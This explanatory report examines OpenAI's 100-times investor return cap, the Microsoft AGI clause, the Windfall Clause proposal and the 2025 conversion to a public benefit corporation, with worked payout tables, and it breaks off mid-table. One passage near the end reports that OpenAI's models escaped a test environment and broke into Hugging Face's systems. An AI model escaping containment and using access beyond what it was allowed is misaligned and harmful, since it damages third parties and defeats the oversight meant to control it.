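# Capped profits, AGI clauses and windfall pledges as bets on very large returns from AGI

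## What a promise about extreme AI profits consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people now do for pay. A company that built it might earn more than any business ever has. Since 2019, OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of researchers at Oxford have written contracts and proposals that specify in advance where that money would go and which business partners would lose their rights.

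OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a company to raise the billions it expected to spend on computing, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit (OpenAI 2019). Microsoft invested $1 billion that July (OpenAI 2019), and the two companies' agreements came to include an AGI clause, under which some of Microsoft's rights would end once AGI existed. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI firms bind themselves to donate part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI.

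All of these are, in effect, bets. If AI turns out to be merely a good business, investors give up nothing under the cap, and signatories give up almost nothing under the Windfall Clause. If AGI never comes, Microsoft gives up nothing under the AGI clause.

### A definition that a contract can use

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is fine for a mission statement, but the parties to a contract could dispute nearly every word of it. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and a system that did all the world's office work might meet the threshold for wages but not for hours. "Outperform" leaves out the price, so it is unclear whether a system counts if it beats a good lawyer at ten times the lawyer's fee. It is also unclear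 from the Charter whether the systems only need to be able to do the work or must actually be doing it.

OpenAI's leaders have also varied the wording. Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, wrote "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous systems", a small change that could still matter in a legal dispute. The chief executive, Sam Altman, departed further from the Charter. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023) describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", a phrase that also appears in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*. This definition refers only to intelligence and leaves out economically valuable work, so a highly intelligent system that could not be trusted to finish a job alone might meet it but not the Charter's. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define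 the term.

The programmer Willison (2026) writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that anyone signing an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs "something a little more concrete".

A condition that people can check usually includes a number, but a number alone is not enough. In a second conditional promise, OpenAI's Charter says the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and would start helping it. The typical condition is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That condition contains two numbers, but nobody can look up whether it has been met. Somebody has to estimate the probability, and the people best placed to do so work for the companies concerned.

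Profit is easier to measure, because accountants already calculate it. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a profit test for AGI, which Willison traces through press reports. AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits. This test is precise, but it measures profit rather than ability. A very popular product could earn $100 billion without outperforming humans at most work, and a system that did outperform them could earn much less if rivals sold something similar.

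### The four parts

A promise about extreme AI profits has four parts: the trigger, meaning the event that brings the obligation into force; the person or body who decides that it has occurred; what changes hands; and who receives it. A fire insurance policy has the same structure. The fire is the trigger, an assessor decides whether it happened and how much it destroyed, and the insurer pays money to the homeowner.

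The trigger can be a capability, as in the AGI clause, or an amount of money, as in OpenAI's cap. O'Keefe and colleagues first described it in words, as profits impossible without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs", and then made it measurable by expressing a firm's profits as a share of gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy. They used a share instead of a dollar figure because a fixed sum that looks enormous today may look ordinary in a much larger economy.

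Who decides whether a promise has been triggered matters most when the trigger is vague. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and a declaration could end or change the rights of Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early. The worry seems reasonable whatever OpenAI's intentions, because a party that gains from a declaration should not be the only one entitled to make it. The two companies later agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI's 2019 structure had addressed a similar conflict by barring board members with a financial stake from voting on payouts to investors. A more precise trigger reduces this problem because it leaves less to decide. The first requirement O'Keefe and colleagues list for their formula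 is that anyone can easily determine whether a firm has paid what it owes.

A promise can transfer things other than cash, such as the right to use OpenAI's technology, which was mainly what was at stake under the AGI clause. Such a right has no market price, and its value would probably have jumped just as Microsoft lost it.

Under the 2019 cap, the recipient was OpenAI's nonprofit. Under the AGI clause, the gain went to OpenAI itself, which would no longer have had to share with Microsoft. The Windfall Clause is meant to benefit humanity broadly, through distributors whom O'Keefe and colleagues left for later research to choose. The recipient is normally the party with a reason to check the sums and to sue if they are wrong. Microsoft has lawyers who can do this, but someone would have to be appointed to do it on humanity's behalf.

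Timing affects all four parts. The Oxford proposal is for firms to commit *ex ante*, before any of them has a serious prospect of the money. Promising to give away part of a fortune has a low expected cost while the fortune is improbable, but that cost rises as the fortune becomes likely. A firm then has a strong reason to refuse to sign, or to renegotiate what it signed earlier.

### Claims on profit, and two ways of counting it

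Profit is a company's revenue minus its costs. A claim on profit is a right to part of what the company pays out. A lender is owed a fixed amount, the loan plus interest, however well the company does. An ordinary shareholder's claim has no upper limit. An investor with a return cap shares in the company's success up to a set total. The right to everything above the investors' caps is a separate asset, called the excess claim. It is worthless in most futures, but in a few it could be worth more than all the other claims combined.

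Investors usually state a cap as a return multiple, which is the total received divided by the sum invested. An investor who puts in $10 million with a cap of 20 times can receive $200 million in all. If the company pays her $25 million a year, she reaches the cap at the end of the eighth year, and from the ninth year the annual $25 million goes to whoever holds the excess claim.

A multiple leaves out time, which greatly affects how generous it is. Twenty times the investment, paid in one sum after ten years, is a return of about 35% a year. Paid after forty years, it is just under 8% a year, which is good but not extraordinary.

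The cap applies to the cumulative total paid since the investment, and the $100 billion test of 2023 also used a cumulative total. The Windfall Clause compares each year's profit with that year's world output. The two kinds of measure are easy to confuse because both involve billions of dollars. A company that earns a steady $10 billion a year will pass a cumulative total of $100 billion in ten years without earning even a hundredth of one percent of world output in any of them. It will then stay above that total permanently. Crossing a yearly threshold requires a very large profit in a single year, and a firm that does so can fall back below it after a bad year.

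Company valuations can also be mistaken for profits. Fortune reported in October 2025 that Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $135 billion, which puts the whole company at $500 billion. This valuation was a price for expected future profits. Nobody had received the money, and the valuation did not change any profit threshold.

### From the value of AI to one firm's profit

Forecasts that AGI will be worth trillions often slide into the conclusion that its developer will earn trillions. Three separate quantities lie between the two:

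- *V*, the value AI creates in a year, counted here as its addition to world output;
- *c*, the capture share, the part of that value which AI developers and their suppliers keep as profit;
- *s*, the leading firm's share of the captured profit.

One firm's yearly profit is then

V × c × s.

Whatever developers and suppliers do not capture goes to everyone else, such as customers who pay lower prices or businesses that earn more by using AI. The leading firm could be a company that sells chips rather than the one that built the best model.

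The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, puts the world economy at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on the IMF's October forecasts, puts the 2026 figure above $128 trillion. These totals convert each country's output to dollars at market exchange rates. Adjusting instead for lower prices in poorer countries raises the IMF projection for 2026 to $222.8 trillion. A contract that mentions GWP therefore has to name the measure, because 0.1% of GWP in the April projections for 2026 is $126 billion at market exchange rates and $223 billion after adjusting for prices.

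If gross world product (GWP) is about $120 trillion at market exchange rates and AI adds 10% to it, the added value V is $12 trillion a year. If the AI industry captures 10% of V as profit, it earns $1.2 trillion a year. A leading company with half of that profit earns $600 billion, which is 0.5% of GWP before AI's addition, or 0.45% of the enlarged $132 trillion. With the newer GWP figure of $128 trillion, the company earns $640 billion and the percentages are the same.

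None of these inputs is a forecast, and the answer depends heavily on each of them. The capture share at least has a historical benchmark. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation in the postwar period.

| Case, with GWP at $120 trillion | V | c | s | Leader's yearly profit | Share of GWP |
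|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $12 trillion | 10% | 50% | $600 billion | 0.5% |
| Ten equal firms | $12 trillion | 10% | 10% | $120 billion | 0.1% |
| Nordhaus's capture share | $12 trillion | 2.2% | 50% | $132 billion | 0.11% |
| Enormous value, thin margins | $60 trillion | 2% | 50% | $600 billion | 0.5% |

In the last case AI adds five times as much to the world economy as in the first, but the leader earns the same. So a firm's profit alone is poor evidence of how much AI has changed the economy, and a trigger that depends on profit may not be met even when that change is very large.

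The table also treats c and s as independent, which is probably too simple. Ten firms with similar models would undercut one another's prices, so a fall in the leader's share would tend to lower the capture share too, and the second case likely overstates what each of the ten would earn. A single firm far ahead of the rest could charge more, and both numbers would rise. Extreme profit for one company therefore requires both a large V and weak competition.

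OpenAI's announcement of the cap shows how easy it is to confuse these quantities. It said that excess returns would belong to the nonprofit and that success should generate "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe its investors and staff. "Value" here means V, or OpenAI's part in it, but the nonprofit's claim was on returns, which are what remains after c and s reduce V. OpenAI could therefore have been right about the value and still had nothing left for the nonprofit.

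The main arrangements, in order of date:

- **March 2019:** OpenAI caps its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigns the excess to its nonprofit.
- **July 2019:** Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI, which plans to license it some "pre-AGI technologies".
- **December 2019:** Oxford researchers propose the Windfall Clause.
- **2023:** Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tie AGI to about $100 billion in total profits.
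- **October 2025:** OpenAI drops the return cap, and an expert panel gains the power to verify AGI.
- **April 2026:** The AGI clause ends; OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* makes payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

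## OpenAI's 100-times cap on investor returns (2019)

### Why a nonprofit went looking for investors

OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion when it started in 2015. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that, by OpenAI's account, only about $130 million of that arrived. Even the full $1 billion would not have lasted long, because OpenAI was competing with Google and Amazon for computing power and for the people who knew how to use it. On the day OpenAI announced its new structure, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote on Reddit that there was "no way of staying at the cutting edge" without spending far more on computing, TechCrunch reported. In October 2019, three months after Microsoft invested $1 billion, Vanian (2019) described that sum as petty cash compared with what OpenAI thought it would need, in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital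 Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*.

A charity cannot sell shares, so its donors get no financial return. It also cannot offer its researchers a stake, which is a large part of how start-ups recruit. An ordinary company can do both, but its shareholders would have owned all the profits from AGI, and OpenAI had promised that AGI would benefit everyone. The capped-profit company was a compromise that let investors and employees get very rich but limited their returns. Altman defended it in an interview in May 2019, arguing that AGI might earn more than any one group of investors ought to own.

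OpenAI had been describing the plan privately for months. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that he heard about it over dinner with Altman in late 2018, when OpenAI was raising $500 million, GeekWire reported. Scott then told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that returns would be "capped at $500B", with the rest going to the nonprofit, according to a filing by Elon Musk's lawyers excerpted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). The $500 billion was a ceiling for the whole structure, and Microsoft's own cap turned out to be far lower.

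Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it and Microsoft over its shift toward profit-making. Most of what outsiders know about the individual caps comes from that case, which went to trial in spring 2026. The exhibits are real company documents, but Musk's lawyers chose them, and some of the figures below come from the lawyers' summary of contracts that OpenAI never published.

### The terms

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership. The nonprofit controlled it as general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners whose payouts were capped.

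The 100-times cap applied only to the first round of investors. OpenAI called it "commensurate with the risks in front of us", negotiated caps with each partner, and expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress and the risk fell. Employees had caps too, and a speaker in STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a recorded Stanford talk, said that people who joined earlier got higher ones. He said that once OpenAI had paid everything it owed to investors and employees, it "becomes a nonprofit again".

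Investors and employees also signed an agreement that the Charter took priority over their returns, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork opened with a large purple box to that effect. OpenAI said, for example, that it was willing to avoid a race by merging with an organization that shared its values, even if investors then received nothing.

Later documents stated the risk to investors more bluntly. Aestas, LLC (2023), the operating agreement of a company through which OpenAI staff held interests, opens with a notice that the business may never make a profit and has no obligation to. OpenAI could also spend all its cash flow on research without owing the members anything. On its website, OpenAI went further and advised investors to regard their money as a donation. heise online's *Investments are donations* reported this advice with some surprise. OpenAI's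 reason was that nobody could know what role money would play after AGI, whereas companies usually give such warnings because they may fail.

Investors' returns were capped, but they had no guaranteed minimum and no date by which OpenAI had to pay them. For employees, the arrangement was otherwise much like start-up shares. Under the Aestas agreement, a quarter of an employee's stake normally vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested in monthly installments over the next three years.

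The nonprofit also shared some control with investors. An OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, gave the limited partners approval rights over major decisions, including changes to the structure and distributions to partners. They voted in proportion to their contributions. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, so the nonprofit could not change the terms without Microsoft's consent.

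### What a $10 million stake would have paid

Suppose a first-round investor put in $10 million, so her returns were capped at $1 billion. The left-hand column below lists what her stake would have paid in total without the cap.

| Stake's share of payouts | Investor receives | Multiple | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | 10 | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 100 | nothing |
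| $10 billion | $1 billion | 100 | $9 billion |

The cap makes no difference in the first two cases, where the investor has multiplied her money by 10 or by 100, and the claim on the excess is worth nothing. In the third, 90% of the payout goes to the nonprofit. If the payout were $100 billion, the nonprofit would receive 99% of it.

The cap changes which risks each side should want to take. A certain $1 billion has the same expected total as a one-in-ten chance of $10 billion with nothing otherwise. An investor whose returns are capped at $1 billion strongly prefers the certain billion, because the gamble is worth only $100 million to her. The nonprofit gets nothing from the certain billion and an expected $900 million from the gamble. The cap therefore removes investors' reason to chase enormous profits at any risk, which was one of its attractions, but it gives the nonprofit that reason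 if the nonprofit cares about money. OpenAI's protection against this was the nonprofit's mission, because the cap itself would not have restrained the nonprofit.

### Microsoft's caps and the order of payment

The first round was small. If $1 billion was 85% of all contributions in June 2019, the total was about $1.18 billion and everyone except Microsoft had put in about $176 million. At 100 times, those investors could have received $17.6 billion between them. (This assumes that all of them had the first-round cap.)

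Microsoft's cap in 2019 was 20 times its investment, or $20 billion. According to the filing that Heath excerpts, OpenAI agreed at Microsoft's request to leave the cap out of the public announcement. In 2021 Altman said the cap was down to "single digits", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. That is consistent with the filing, in which Microsoft's further investments of $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 were both capped at six times.

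| Investor | Amount invested | Cap | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2019 | about $176 million (inferred) | 100 times | about $17.6 billion |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times | $60 billion |

The multiples fell, as OpenAI had said they would, but the total it might have to pay investors rose. A return of six times $10 billion is $60 billion, more than three times what the whole first round could collect at 100 times. Public debate about the cap has mostly focused on the 100-times figure, which by 2023 applied to a small part of the money invested.

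Microsoft's three caps add up to $92 billion. GeekWire reported that the same figure appears in a January 2023 memo from its president, Brad Smith, to the board, and that Musk's lawyers asked Nadella about it when he testified. It is close to the roughly $100 billion in total profits that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used that year to define AGI.

The 2023 deal also settled who would be paid first. *OpenAI’s $100 billion mega deal doesn’t make a lot of sense* (Hays, 2024) reports that Microsoft was to receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. An earlier account, *Microsoft Boosts Its Investment in OpenAI*, gives the share as 75% of revenue, which would have been a much heavier burden on a company that was losing money. The filing describes a profit split that gave Microsoft 49% and the nonprofit 2% until the outside investors had received their full returns.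 That leaves 49% for the other investors and the employees.

If these reports fit together, OpenAI would have had to pay out about $17 billion for Microsoft to recover its $13 billion. Microsoft's remaining $79 billion, at 49% of profits, would have required another $161 billion. OpenAI would therefore have distributed nearly $180 billion before Microsoft reached its cap. The nonprofit would have received about $3 billion by then from its 2%.

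Other holders also had caps to reach. David Schizer, a tax scholar who testified for Musk, said OpenAI had to make $275 billion to satisfy everyone, as reported by Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. The filing gives $261 billion for outside investors. The columnist Matt Levine estimated about $272 billion, as cited by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. These figures may not cover the same holders, but the excess claim starts above $260 billion in payouts in all three.

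The nonprofit also had a capped claim within that total. The 2023 agreement credited it with contributing intellectual property worth $60.8 million and allowed it up to 100 times that, or $6.08 billion. This is 2.2% of the $275 billion, and Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution had really been 15 times as important. When asked about the $92 billion, Nadella said it could as easily have been zero. He has a point about the risk, but the nonprofit was taking the same risk and was to receive most of its reward only after everyone else had been paid.

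### "Orders of magnitude"

OpenAI justified the cap by forecasting that it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than any existing company, "in which case all ..." (quoted by thezvi).

In mid-2019 OpenAI could have owed the first round and Microsoft at most about $38 billion, excluding employees. If "orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold, the claim required at least $3.8 trillion in value. By 2023 the amount owed was about $275 billion, so the same claim required $27.5 trillion, more than a fifth of the world's annual output. Each sale of new stakes made the original expectation harder to meet. The value would also have had to become trillions of dollars in distributed profit before "all but a fraction" could reach the nonprofit as money.

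### A cap that rises by 20% a year

In November 2023 The Economist reported that, under a rule change, the 100-times cap would rise by 20% a year starting in 2025. OpenAI had not announced the change. The court filing later described the same yearly increase, at least for Microsoft, and GeekWire reported that a footnote in Smith's memo set it out. Luciano-Adams reports that the targets rose by 20% a year on top of inflation.

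After *n* years the first-round multiple would be

100 × 1.2ⁿ.

That is about 249 after five years, 619 after ten and 3,834 after twenty. With 3% inflation compounded on top, the ten-year figure would be about 832. The increases seem to have compounded, because Musk's lawyer said that Microsoft's $92 billion would have more than doubled in under four years. That fits compound increases of 20% a year, whereas simple increases of 20% would have taken five years to double it.

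If OpenAI paid nothing on the $10 million stake for ten years and then paid the stake's $10 billion at once, the cap would by then be $6.19 billion instead of $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive $3.8 billion instead of $9 billion. If OpenAI made the same payment after twenty years, the cap would be $38 billion and the nonprofit would receive nothing.

The combined cap for all holders would grow from $275 billion to $1.7 trillion after ten years without payouts, and to $10.5 trillion after twenty. If the increase applied only to amounts still unpaid, which seems the natural reading, the caps worked like a loan at 20% annual interest. OpenAI would have had to pay out more than $55 billion in the first year to keep the balance from growing. According to Hays, OpenAI had revenue of a little over $3 billion in 2024 and was far from profitable.

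Before this change, the nonprofit owned everything above a fixed sum, so it could wait, because any company that kept growing would eventually pass that sum. Afterwards, the investors' caps rose by 20% a year, and the nonprofit could count on a share only if OpenAI grew faster. For example, a company worth $500 billion with $275 billion of caps still to fill would leave $225 billion for the nonprofit. If the company's value then grew by 10% a year, which is good for a business that size, the caps would overtake it during the seventh year and the nonprofit's claim would be worth nothing. Schizer also complained in court that the increases would come out of the nonprofit's residual.

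There is a reasonable case for increasing the cap somewhat over time. OpenAI could reinvest its cash for as long as it liked, and a fixed cap loses value with every year of delay, so an investor who might wait until 2045 for $1 billion would want compensation. Inflation plus a modest rate of interest would have been enough, but 20% above inflation is closer to what venture investors hope to earn when things go well. The increase had little time to take effect, because OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025.

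### Was the cap too high?

Many people in 2019 thought the cap was too high to be a meaningful limit. TechCrunch reported concern that returns were "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals. Vice wrote that OpenAI now existed partly to enrich venture capitalists. In a July 2019 email, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

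Whether a cap of 10 times would have been enough depends on the chance of success. Suppose an investor wants an average return of 20% a year over ten years, which means an expected payout of 6.2 times her money, and that the company pays her either the full cap or nothing. With a cap of 100, she needs a chance of success of at least 6.2%. With a cap of 20 she needs 31%, and with a cap of 10 she needs 62%. Few people in March 2019 would have given a laboratory with about 100 employees and no products a 62% chance of returning 10 times its investors' money. The same TechCrunch article that proposed the lower multiple also said that AGI was nowhere near being achieved. A cap of 100 was high but not unreasonable for investors who stood to gain only a financial return.

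Microsoft accepted a cap of 20 times its investment four months later. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI could have bargained harder, because Microsoft also got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial license to its technology. Hood expected most of the money to come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. That revenue was not a return on the investment, so the cap did not apply to it. Quartz (2026) reported testimony that Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship by the time of the trial. When an investor is also a supplier, the cap's failure to cover such revenue seems a more serious weakness than how high the cap was set.

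### Or too low?

The opposite criticism is that ordinary success would have been enough to bring investors' returns to 100 times, so the cap took money from early investors well before anything like AGI. OpenAI's growth since 2019 makes this a fair question. Investors valued the company at $730 billion in February 2026, and PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI’s beginnings in trial* (2026) gives $852 billion by late April.

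OpenAI published no valuation in 2019, so the starting value is a guess. One guess is about $1.2 billion, the sum of what the partners had contributed, including the nonprofit's intellectual property. A higher guess is $3 billion. The rise to $730 billion is a gain of 243 times from $3 billion, or about 600 times from $1.2 billion.

An early investor would not have made that much, because of dilution. Each time a company issues new stakes to raise money, the existing ones become smaller fractions of the whole. An investor would be at exactly 100 times if their fraction had shrunk by 59% from a starting valuation of $3 billion, or by about 84% from $1.2 billion. The cap can also be tested without guessing the 2019 price. The first round's combined cap of $17.6 billion is 2.4% of $730 billion, so those investors would have passed it on paper if together they still held more than 2.4% of the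 company. They quite possibly did, but the exhibits are not enough to confirm it.

A gain on paper would not have counted toward the cap, though, and the $730 billion valuation was for shares with no cap. No sensible buyer would pay more than $1 billion for a capped stake with $1 billion left to collect, so the early investors' old stakes would never have shown a gain of 243 times. Part of the difference in price between the capped and uncapped stakes is what removing the cap was worth to the early investors.

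Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Can Not Have Money Both Ways* (May 2025) noted that SoftBank, a later investor putting in $30 billion at a high valuation, was unlikely to make 100 times its money, or $3 trillion. It said early backers such as Khosla Ventures and Peter Thiel would probably gain more from lifting the cap.

Some people who think the cap was too low also argue that raising it would have taken very little from the rest of the world. If AGI's profits are practically unlimited, they say, investors could take 10,000 times their money and still leave nearly everything to the nonprofit. This depends on the size of the investment. The argument works for the first round, where 10,000 times $176 million is $1.8 trillion. But 10,000 times Microsoft's $13 billion is $130 trillion, about as much as the whole world produces in a year, and a claim that large could leave nothing for the nonprofit.

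An investment can grow 100-fold without AGI. People who bought Amazon's shares when it went public in 1997 and kept them have made far more than 100 times their money from a business of shops and data centers. A successful software company could also have reached the first round's $17.6 billion. OpenAI's own case is less clear. Its valuation rose several hundredfold before it had declared AGI, but many of the buyers at $730 billion were presumably paying for the chance that it would achieve it.

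Investors could therefore have reached the 100-times cap without AGI. If OpenAI had continued to sell few claims on its profits and had kept the caps fixed, a great commercial success of a familiar kind would have been enough to start sending money to the nonprofit. But by 2023 OpenAI had sold much larger claims and agreed to let the caps grow by 20% a year. From then on, the nonprofit would receive money only if profits came much closer to the extraordinary levels that OpenAI had predicted in 2019.

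## The removal of the cap and the nonprofit's new stake (2025)

### From separate charity to controlling shareholder

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to sell investors ordinary shares with no cap on returns. On December 27 it announced a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance that purpose, the interests of the people the company affects and the interests of its shareholders, but does not rank the three.

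Under the plan in OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit would have exchanged its claims for shares at a "fair valuation" and stopped running the business. The PBC would "run and control" operations, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The announcement described the existing caps without saying whether they would stay, though Fortune (2024) expected the limits on investors' returns to change. In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit might get shares worth about $30 billion. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) estimates that stake at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations is used. The statement comes from Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose organizers include a former OpenAI employee and several legal and AI policy advocates.

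Critics objected at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, feared that a separate, well-funded charity would leave the business free to become a "normal company". In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and Not For Private Gain sent its own open letter.

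On May 5 OpenAI revised the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC after all and also become a large shareholder. OpenAI (2025) attributed the change to conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The company still intended to remove the caps. It later announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, and on October 28 it completed the recapitalization, which replaced one set of financial claims on the company with another. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

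### Why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares

Altman explained the change in a letter to employees in May, writing that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

The number of companies seems a poor reason for removing the cap. Competition lowers the profit that any one developer can expect, which makes investors less likely to reach their caps, but a cap they are unlikely to reach costs them very little.

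Competition for money is a better reason for removing the cap. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that many potential investors had recently turned the company down because it could not offer them ordinary equity. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion, and Meta and Google planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion respectively in 2025. OpenAI's own needs had also grown. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but by May 2025 Altman was writing of hundreds of billions, and perhaps eventually trillions.

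The old stakes were also hard to value. Levine explained in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (2025) that investors had rights to different cash flows from OpenAI's future profits. A buyer had to work out who would get paid first and how fast everyone else's cap was rising. Altman told reporters that the new structure would be "more understandable" and would make acquisitions easier (Fortune, 2025).

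A single cap for all investors would also have been simpler, but it would not have helped OpenAI compete with companies that had no cap. It is hard to know how many investors refused, or whether the cap or the complexity put them off, because the only account comes from OpenAI, in a letter to an official who could have blocked the deal.

### The Foundation's shares and its warrant

The Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders own the same type of stock, so the Foundation's stake gains and loses value in proportion to everyone else's.

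The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares in the future at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI described the possible gain as "significant additional equity" but did not publish the number of shares.

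OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the recapitalization, so a tenfold rise in its share price would take it to $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares. To rise tenfold in 15 years, the share price would have to grow by about 16.6% a year.

Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when the public might need caution. It read the condition as a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years, but OpenAI's description refers to the price at expiration, so reaching the target early would earn nothing extra. This weakens the incentive to hurry, though the Foundation would still have one if the price were somewhat short of the target in 2038.

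### What the attorneys general required

Charities have no shareholders to sue on their behalf. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, who holds that office, reviewed the plan for a year and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to advise her on the finances. She coordinated with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. By Not For Private Gain's count, they obtained 20 concessions between them. The main ones, mostly from Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), were:

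- The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the PBC's board.
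- The PBC must follow the principles in the Charter, including the promise to help a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the PBC or in the PBC's mission.

None of these conditions restored the excess claim. Jennings had set out to ensure that the nonprofit got fair financial treatment, but her announcement included no estimate of the claim's worth.

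Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. That seems too strong, since the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, although it took him back after nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him. Not For Private Gain objected more narrowly that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

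The evidence since then is mixed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance. But in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. In a September update, Not For Private Gain (2026) could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier failures that led to the break-in. The group found no sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help the committee oversee the company. OpenAI had also not yet named the second independent director, with about a month left to do so.

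### The old claim and the new one compared

Let P be the total that OpenAI ever pays out to its owners, and C the sum of all the caps. Under the old structure, the nonprofit received

P − C if P was greater than C, and otherwise nothing.

(This leaves out its own small capped stake, which could pay at most about $6 billion.) A flat share *f* gives the Foundation

f × P.

The two amounts are equal when P − C = f × P, or

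P = C / (1 − f).

With *f* at 26%, the old claim pays more once total payouts pass about 1.35 times the caps.

OpenAI never published the caps, and it sold more stakes after 2023, so any value for C is an assumption. A low value is $275 billion, the total Schizer gave in court for the 2023 agreements. A high value is $4.2 trillion, which that total would reach in 2040, when the warrant expires, if it rose by 20% a year for 15 years with no payouts. The old and new claims are equal at payouts of $372 billion in the low case and $5.7 trillion in the high case.

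The warrant is harder to include because its size is secret. The Foundation valued it at about $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts. The Black–Scholes formula, a standard method of pricing such rights, gives a rough estimate of how many shares that implies. With a volatility of 60% a year and an interest rate of 4%, a right to *all* of OpenAI's value above $5 trillion would have been worth about $280 billion, so the warrant would cover roughly a tenth of the value above $5 trillion. A lower volatility would imply a larger share. The last column of the table assumes exactly a tenth, and treats OpenAI's whole value in 2040 as money to divide among its owners.

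| Total to divide | Old claim, caps of $275 billion | Old claim, caps of $4.2 trillion | 26% of shares | 26% plus assumed warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | nothing | $52 billion | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $225 billion | nothing | $130 billion | $130 billion |
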